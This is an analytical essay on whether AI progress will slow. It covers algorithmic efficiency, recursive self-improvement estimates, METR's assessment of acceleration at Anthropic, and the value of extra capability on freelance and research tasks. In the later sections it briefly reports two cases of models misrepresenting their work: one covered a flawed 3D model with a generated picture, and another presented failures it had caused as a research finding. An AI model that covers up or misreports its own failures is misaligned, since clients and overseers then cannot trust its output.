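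If the Claude figures are typical, methods contribute more to progress than the 56 percent the formula gives. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, suggests perhaps 60 to 80 percent. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described the same shift toward methods. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, had risen that year from about 10 to 25 percent, largely without bigger training runs.

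### Shifting the curve and making it steeper

Toby Ord's objection to the charts for reasoning models, that a better method may only shift the curve without making it steeper, also applies to efficiency. It is a good objection if methods improve only once. But if they improve sixfold every year, that alone increases effective compute tenfold in about 15 months, and the developer can take the next step in performance without a larger training run. The curve stays just as shallow, but performance keeps rising as long as researchers keep shifting it.

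Some inventions do make the curve steeper, but they have a drawback. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They undid improvements to a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test still left the total below a factor of 100.

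They found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. The largest improvement came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute levels of 2023 gives a reduction of about 350 times. Dividing compute better between model size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7, and this reduction also grows with scale. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction is a factor of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

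A developer with little compute would have gained far less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a saving of only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than chips improved over a decade. Because the saving grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise without new inventions. A company that keeps using Transformers will see its advantage over LSTMs grow every year, but only while its compute keeps growing. Researchers without enough compute for large experiments might also overlook inventions that look unimpressive in small ones.

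So the earlier estimate of 0.30 units a year without compute growth may be too high. It is hard to say by how much, because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope grows large when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that improvements in the scaling exponents were negligible, although it relied on historical results instead of new experiments. Neither study covers reinforcement learning.

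*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favored large scale and uses an extreme formula, capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, to illustrate how compute can limit the gains from better methods. *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further does nothing until compute grows. The paper also suggests that past gains may have favored large scale because researchers expected to have more compute each year and developed methods to suit it. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for methods that work better at that scale. Compute grew throughout the period, so we can't tell from the historical record whether they would have succeeded.

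### Whether progress has sped up or slowed down

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. If rising costs were already overwhelming the growth in compute and efficiency, the index should have started to flatten. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Ho and colleagues had found the same acceleration in the index, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their test also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none, so their result was weak evidence by itself.

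Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding check. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, then compared how well each predicted scores over the following six months. They repeated this with later dates and with four ways of deciding which models to count. On the capability index, METR's time horizons, and a combined mathematics index, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

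The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress in other kinds of work may have been steadier.

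Data from 2026 suggest another acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal records and published its findings in November. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought the company's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

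Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index favors tasks that are easy to check, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate also includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos.

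A jump like that can come from a one-time increase in spending. Todd noted earlier in 2026 that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. If Anthropic raised its training compute by an unusual amount, that would have brought later gains forward without raising the long-run pace. Loss also fell faster at OpenAI in 2026. The company mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

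### The record of forecasts

Others had expected a slowdown before Diallo. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models. In an excerpt that Willison (2024) reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe" but bets that they will continue to hold. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* was more pessimistic. It noted that companies had apparently trained large models without releasing them, and argued that they would have sold these models, even at a high price, if the models had been dramatically better.

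This was a reasonable inference about pretraining, and OpenAI's loss indeed barely changed until late 2025. But it would have failed as a forecast of AI progress, because reasoning models were already improving quickly by means other than pretraining. Even a simple extrapolation of the index from September 2024 was slightly too low over the following year.

Forecasters who expected continued progress have also tended to expect too little. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. In a survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave it 8 percent.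 METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic, which measures capabilities rather than effective compute, already has a threefold acceleration at the upper end of its range.

Benjamin Todd checked the accuracy of 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress will soon plateau, though it can't show how long the growth in inputs will last.

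### If spending stopped growing

A fall in investment would limit research experiments as well as the size of training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which take compute, and that new improvements may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, efficiency grows quickly only while compute does. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would halve, and the growth rates of efficiency and time horizons would eventually halve too.

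The next table compares this assumption with the more optimistic one that methods keep improving sixfold a year regardless of how compute changes. The row for 1.4-fold growth shows roughly what would happen if spending stayed constant while chips improved.

| Yearly growth of compute | Index gain per year if efficiency gains continue | Index gain per year if they depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
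| 4 times | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 times | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 times | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.30 | falls towards 0 |

With constant spending, then, progress would continue at about two thirds of its usual pace in one case and a quarter in the other. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent rate seven years later than the trend suggests.

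Their model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do enough of the research to make up for scarce compute. They tested part of the model on two families of AI models and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, with some flattening among the largest. METR's findings at Anthropic fit the model less well, since the pace of progress there nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute, though compute for experiments may have grown faster.

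A single cut in spending would slow progress much less than a lasting end to spending growth. Halving the compute for a training run lowers the index by about 0.12 units, which developers would make up in less than three months at the usual pace. But if they also had to halve their experiments, the search for better methods would slow for as long as the cut lasted.

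## When the technology helps improve itself

A better language model can help developers build the next one by writing code, suggesting experiments and looking for better training methods, whereas a faster car doesn't help engineers design the next engine. In the formulas for cars and chips, people supply the input at a rate that doesn't depend on how good the product already is. For AI, part of the input now comes from the product itself, and premise 4 of Diallo's argument leaves out this possibility.

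When AI helps improve itself, diminishing returns still apply, but the feedback adds a factor that the car comparison leaves out. If the feedback is weak, progress still slows once compute stops growing. If it is strong enough, progress speeds up by itself and the car comparison gives the wrong forecast.

### Three rounds of feedback

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) studies an extreme case in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, network designs and the tools around a model. A software intelligence explosion would be a period in which this research progresses faster and faster.

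The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When software performance doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, because they can run either twice as many copies of the model or a better model.

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as much research as the last. If *r* is 1.3, it takes about 1.7 times as much. But each doubling also doubles the workforce. The next table starts with 1,000 AI researchers who need 30 days for the first doubling.

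| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-days needed (*r* = 0.7) | Days taken (*r* = 0.7) | Researcher-days needed (*r* = 1.3) | Days taken (*r* = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 81,000 | 40 | 51,000 | 26 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 217,000 | 54 | 87,000 | 22 |

Each round takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. When *r* is 0.7, each round is 35 percent longer than the last, and when *r* is 1.3, each is 15 percent shorter. When *r* is 1, every round takes 30 days and software improves exponentially.

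Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Even with an *r* of 1.3, the third doubling takes almost three times as much research as the first, but by then four times as many researchers are working on it. Since *r* already includes the rising difficulty, we can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether progress will fade.

Each doubling of the transistor count on computer chips, for example, took about 14 percent more research than the last, according to Bloom and colleagues' figures. That corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Davidson estimates *r* at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though these estimates may be somewhat too high. Moore's law would have accelerated if chips could have done all the research on their successors and nobody had needed to build factories.

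Even with the same feedback, progress in car speed would have slowed. Suppose engineers could add power at a rate proportional to the speed of their latest model. Top speed varies with the cube root of power, so *r* is one third. Each doubling of speed would require eight times as much added power as the last, but engineers would be adding it only twice as fast, so each doubling would take four times as long.

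Neither case in the table can continue forever. With an *r* of 1.3, the rounds shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinite performance after 203 days, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed number of chips can do, reaching zero at the limit. They see no reason to think this limit is only slightly above human ability. With an *r* of 0.7, progress could still be fast for a while, since the first five doublings, which multiply performance by 32, take only about ten months.

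### Estimating r from human research

People still do much of the research, so nobody can observe what happens when it is fully automated. Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
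| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's five fields, but its uncertainty range, from 0.8 to 2.4, includes 1. They warn readers not to rely much on the last row, which they calculated by comparing a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

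They then adjust these figures upwards. Better training methods multiply the gains from later stages of training and from better tools, which might double *r*. New abilities, which the efficiency figures don't capture well, might double it again. Their best guess is an *r* of roughly 1 to 4 if compute keeps growing as it has.

Human researchers duplicate one another's work, so an estimate based on growing human teams already includes some of the waste that duplication would cause among a million AI researchers. Ord's figures suggest that teams of agents lose about as much to poor division of labor as teams of people do.

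The first jump in research effort could also be smaller than one would expect from the number of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading model of 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect millions of copies for later models. They guess that full automation could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But the first systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

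### Limits from chips and training time

During the period these estimates cover, researchers had more chips almost every year and used them to run more and larger experiments. More compute may also have given them new easy ideas to find, because methods that are useless in small models can work in large ones. With a fixed supply of chips, both advantages disappear. Eth and Davidson therefore halved their range for *r*, to between 0.5 and 2. This is equivalent to assuming that twice as many AI researchers with the same chips do only 1.4 times as much useful research.

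They don't cut it further because researchers could partly work around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also find errors in an experiment before it starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or rely on smaller experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic, since in their model efficiency gains eventually end if compute stops growing.

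Training time is another possible bottleneck, because pretraining a leading model takes months. If every new generation took that long, faster research would not help much. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still increase effective compute tenfold. Shortening the run this way uses about a third of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

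Together, the researchers' estimates make accelerating progress plausible. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" if chips are fixed and nobody intervenes, but say we can't be confident either way. That conclusion depends heavily on the halving, which rests on judgment because no experiment has measured how much research AI can do with a fixed supply of chips.

### Methods that need more compute to pay off

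Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important inventions save more compute in larger models, which is a problem for these estimates. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this lowers *r* but thinks the effect is small.

Mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, could save more compute in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, it saves a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in one with 100,000 times as much compute. If researchers measure its value after compute has grown, they credit it with the larger saving. During an intelligence explosion on fixed chips, compute would barely grow after the discovery, so the invention would save much less.

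Davidson thinks AI companies avoid most of this error because they probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In a second invented example, a company uses its 2025 methods in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 methods in a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The older methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold.

For a fairer comparison, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the older methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain would be 2.5-fold. Since *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain, this correction lowers *r* by about a quarter. An *r* of 2 would fall to about 1.5, which is still high enough for accelerating progress. An *r* of 1.3 would fall to 0.99, which is slightly too low.

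A small correction can therefore still change the conclusion if *r* is close to 1. Davidson's defense is also weaker for his and Eth's figures than for AI companies' figures, because Eth and Davidson's estimate of language model efficiency comes partly from data for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in that period to inventions that depend on scale.

### The case that the loop is too weak

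Ramez Naam was much more skeptical in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, but he sees no evidence of a runaway process.

His main evidence is how often OpenAI's models complete the company's own research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time were those that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. By a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that links benchmark scores to METR's time horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol should have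 managed tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

Naam also cites figures from Anthropic, whose models collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the company's AI research tasks but completed none autonomously. A fully automated researcher would have to link many such tasks over weeks or months.

Naam grants that OpenAI's research tasks and METR's test tasks are too different for a strict comparison. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be the next to do so, and that everyone needs better data. A model can also speed up research long before it can work alone. A project still moves faster if an engineer has to correct the model every 15 minutes but the model writes the code ten times as fast.

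Naam's estimate and Eth and Davidson's may differ because they describe different stages of automation. Let *s* be the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI software improves by 1 percent. The loop sustains itself if *r* × *s* is above 1. Eth and Davidson's basic model has an *s* of 1, because AI does all the research. While people still do the most important parts, *s* is lower. If *r* were 1.3 and *s* were 0.15, today's loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, but full automation could still start an explosion. So the dispute is partly about how quickly *s* will rise.

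### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

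The evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, the history of algorithmic efficiency, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark result was that growth in Anthropic's capability index sped up 1.9-fold, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier growth was underestimated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'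 models.

METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends partly on growing compute. The formula for yearly progress shows why. Effective compute normally grows by 1.38 powers of ten a year. At 1.9 times that pace, it would grow by 2.62 powers of ten. If training compute kept growing only fourfold a year, methods would have to improve about 100-fold a year instead of sixfold. Even 1.3 times the normal pace would require a 16-fold improvement a year. These figures assume that industry averages apply to Anthropic.

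METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen about 20 percent without AI. According to Brinsa, the evaluators think other causes played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI helped mainly as an assistant. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now they try far more ideas.

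A doubled pace doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. If AI tools doubled research effort once, progress would at first be twice as fast whatever the value of *r*. It would then slow as the easier ideas ran out, unless effort kept growing. METR saw no bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

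Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed so much that, according to METR, readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgment far more than would be ideal. Some of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team did not fully agree on what it meant.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

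### Measures of AI's share of the research

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. According to Todd, they estimated a productivity gain of about 2 times from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and about 4 times from Mythos. By October, employees using the best internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times in informal polls, according to The Indian Express.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees voted with emoji in a chat program. Even if their answers were accurate, overall progress would not speed up by the same factor. If half of a project's time went to tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast and the other half to waiting for training runs to finish, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate for the company.

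Counting lines of code has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Experiments that measure how much AI speeds up developers are becoming harder to run. Researchers usually decide at random whether a developer may use AI on each task, then compare how long the tasks take. But METR (2026) found that developers had started to hold back the tasks on which AI helped most. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, for fear of not being allowed to use AI. Without those tasks, a trial will probably underestimate how much AI helps, whereas polls probably overestimate it.

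### Measurements that could settle the dispute

AI companies could test much of this with records they already have or could easily produce. Davidson wants them to publish how well each year's new methods work at the previous year's level of compute. This would give an efficiency figure that growing compute doesn't inflate.

They would also have to count all the research effort, because leaving some out makes the feedback look stronger than it is. Suppose a company's methods become six times as efficient in a year in which the cumulative work of its human researchers doubles. Counting only that work gives an *r* of 2.6. If cumulative effort quadrupled once the work of its AI agents is included, *r* is only 1.3.

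The effect of compute for experiments needs a separate estimate, because Eth and Davidson's range depends so heavily on it. A company could give several teams the same chips but different numbers of agents, and compare how much each team improves a model. If a team with four times as many agents achieved hardly any more improvement, chips would be the bottleneck and the self-improvement loop would be weak. If the larger teams kept finding better methods, Naam's case would be much harder to defend.

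Another useful series would be the share of real research tasks that models complete without help, grouped by how long the tasks take people. It would show how fast *s* is rising. If, in late 2027, models still needed help with most tasks that take people more than an hour, full automation would look distant however well the models did on benchmarks.

The most direct test is whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last while staff numbers and compute for experiments stay roughly constant. In the third round of the earlier table, the doubling takes 54 days with an *r* of 0.7 and 22 days with an *r* of 1.3. Once AI does most of the research, a difference that large should be visible within a few generations of models, even with rough measurements.

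METR saw several of these records at Anthropic, but the public did not. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster."

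## Whether extra performance is worth having

Premise 5 of Diallo's argument is that more performance would be of little use anyway. If so, developers gain little from faster AI research, because customers have no reason to pay for the resulting models. The premise is convincing for people who use AI to do familiar tasks a little faster, but much weaker for work that today's models can't finish.

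### Time saved on the road

Travel time is inversely proportional to speed, so each equal increase in speed saves less time than the one before. The table shows this for a 60-mile trip.

| Increase in speed | Time before | Time after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 mph | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 to 50 mph | 90 minutes | 72 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 100 to 110 mph | 36 minutes | 32.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
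| 300 to 310 mph | 12 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 23 seconds |

The time saved by driving one km/h faster falls with the square of speed, while the extra power needed rises roughly with the square of speed. For the Bugatti Veyron, saving one second on a given trip takes about 200 times as much extra power at 400 km/h as at 100 km/h.

On public roads, a higher top speed stops helping once a car can go as fast as law and safety allow. Those limits keep Diallo's car below 90 mph, so *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* treats the rise in top speeds from 120 to 170 mph as worthless to a commuter. Even without a speed limit, a driver who covers the 60 miles at 65 mph could save at most the 55 minutes the trip takes.

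But these figures assume that the driver always makes the same trip. Faster cars also let people go to places that used to be too far away. In an hour, a driver who can go in any direction can reach about 940 more square miles at 20 mph than at 10, and about 6,600 more at 110 mph than at 100. The benefit of each extra 10 mph shrinks if people make the same trips and grows if they use the speed to go farther. Premise 5 depends on a similar assumption about what people do with AI.

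### The case that models are already good enough

Diallo's claim is strongest for short, familiar tasks. Suppose a courtesy email takes five minutes to write without AI and one minute with a model as good as GPT-4, including checking. A perfect model could save only one more minute. Diallo adds that people can hardly tell leading models apart by their summaries. Someone who needs only emails, summaries and answers to routine questions should therefore choose a model by price and reliability.

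Clayton Christensen described the same pattern in other industries in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Companies often improve a product faster than their customers' needs grow. Once the product does more than most customers can use, they stop paying for further improvement and choose by reliability, convenience and price instead. Simpler products can then compete. In the 1980s, makers of desktop computers switched to smaller disk drives once these held enough data, although larger drives held more.

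At a conference in November 2026, heads of companies that use AI described cutting costs by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and by paying for only as much intelligence as a task needs, according to Newcomer. OpenAI designed GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. On a programming benchmark, it came within half a percentage point of the company's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Many OpenAI employees try Sol first, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

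Zvi Mowshowitz similarly advises in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, for most household uses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 will not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, the model the company recommends for most tasks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he adds that people now feel they mostly have enough artificial intelligence and would prefer some "artificial wisdom", such as a better grasp of what the user wants.

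This is good evidence that many tasks don't need the strongest model available, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was enough. The cheap models that now do routine work are products of the progress that is useless according to premise 5. Opus 5.5 is more than three years newer than GPT-4, and Sol beat OpenAI's previous flagship on the company's own test of challenging everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost.

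### Work that pays only when it is finished

Some work is worth little or nothing until it reaches a certain standard. A proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem, and a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river can't carry traffic. On such tasks, a model can improve for years without any visible benefit and then suddenly become useful. For example, OpenAI's run of solutions to open mathematical problems began only when the company switched to a stronger model.

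*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can finish ordinary paid work. It used 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and games. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

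Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found that 46 percent of all the agents' submissions were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The agents differed more in quality than their earnings suggest. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs. Based on the resulting scores, evaluators would prefer Manus's work to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 64 percent of the time. But a client would have rejected at least 97 percent of either agent's work, so Manus's advantage had almost no commercial value.

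Later models passed the threshold on many more projects. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of them in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice its figure for Opus 5.5. Two models that seem equally good at household tasks can therefore differ greatly on freelance projects.

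Suppose a freelancer charges a client $200, an agent's attempt costs $10, and checking it costs another $10. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. Trying the agent first then saves money on average only if it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time.

| Best result on the index | Projects completed | Average saving per project |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | −$15 |
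| Mid-2026 | 16.1% | $12 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $63 |

This client would have lost money using the October 2025 agent but saved some using the mid-2026 one. That calculation depends on checking the work cheaply and accurately, which may get harder as the work improves. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 covered up a flawed 3D model of a building with an attractive picture from an image generator. AI judges would make checking cheaper, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

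If nobody checks the work, a small rise in reliability can matter even more. Suppose each success saves $1 and each mistake costs $20. A model that is right 94 percent of the time loses $26 per hundred tasks, but one that is right 97 percent of the time gains $37. An improvement of three percentage points, which would look marginal on a benchmark, makes the model worth using. Small differences in accuracy per step have an even larger effect when a project has many steps, as the formula for long tasks showed.

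*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found the same kind of threshold in tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

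Making a basic chart is the only task that has crossed the threshold so far. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither newer model met the employee standard.

### Revenue and returns

Toby Ord called the scaling of language models poor, but he also pointed out in his Forethought essay that their financial returns might scale well. If each equal step in performance takes ten times the compute, a developer's return per dollar stays the same as long as each step also multiplies the model's value by ten. If each step multiplies the value by only five, the return per dollar halves with each step. Ord notes that if value grows faster than cost, each dollar earns more than the one before, which would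 explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion by August 2026, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will make nearly five times as much capital investment in 2026 as in 2023, according to a projection in the same report. But Anthropic started from a very low base, and part of its growth came from new customers who might have been content with a weaker model.

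Prices are better evidence that some customers want more performance. AI as good as GPT-3.5 cost about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, both more than a hundred times that 7-cent price. Customers also pay twice those prices to run the model 2.5 times as fast. A company would struggle to sell at such prices if the cheapest models met every customer's needs.

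The wider economy has so far gained less from the spending. Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, a fraction of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year. Stanford University's AI100 project, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, concluded in November that "AI is not yet paying its way." *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The panel also agrees with Diallo that data is running short and that the next phase will rely on better algorithms and smaller models.

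Company surveys have found similar results. In a 2026 survey of more than 4,400 chief executives by the consulting firm PwC, 56 percent had seen no financial benefit from AI, and only 12 percent had seen both higher revenue and lower costs, according to ITPro's *How to benchmark AI budgets to optimize ROI*.

Some of the benefit may be real but hard to see in company accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. The report also found productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* reports that the return is difficult to measure inside a company, partly because it takes time to appear in the accounts.

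Weak returns don't by themselves support premise 5. Returns would be weak if models already did everything useful, but also if models still fell just short of the standard that most paid work requires. Hong and colleagues give the second explanation, which implies that companies need better models. The rise in the Remote Labor Index also favors it, at least for freelance projects.

### Reliability as a kind of performance

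Diallo wants developers to work on reliability instead of power. For a car, these are largely separate goals, since a stronger engine doesn't improve the brakes. But a language model that makes fewer mistakes also performs better, and more compute may be one way to reduce those mistakes.

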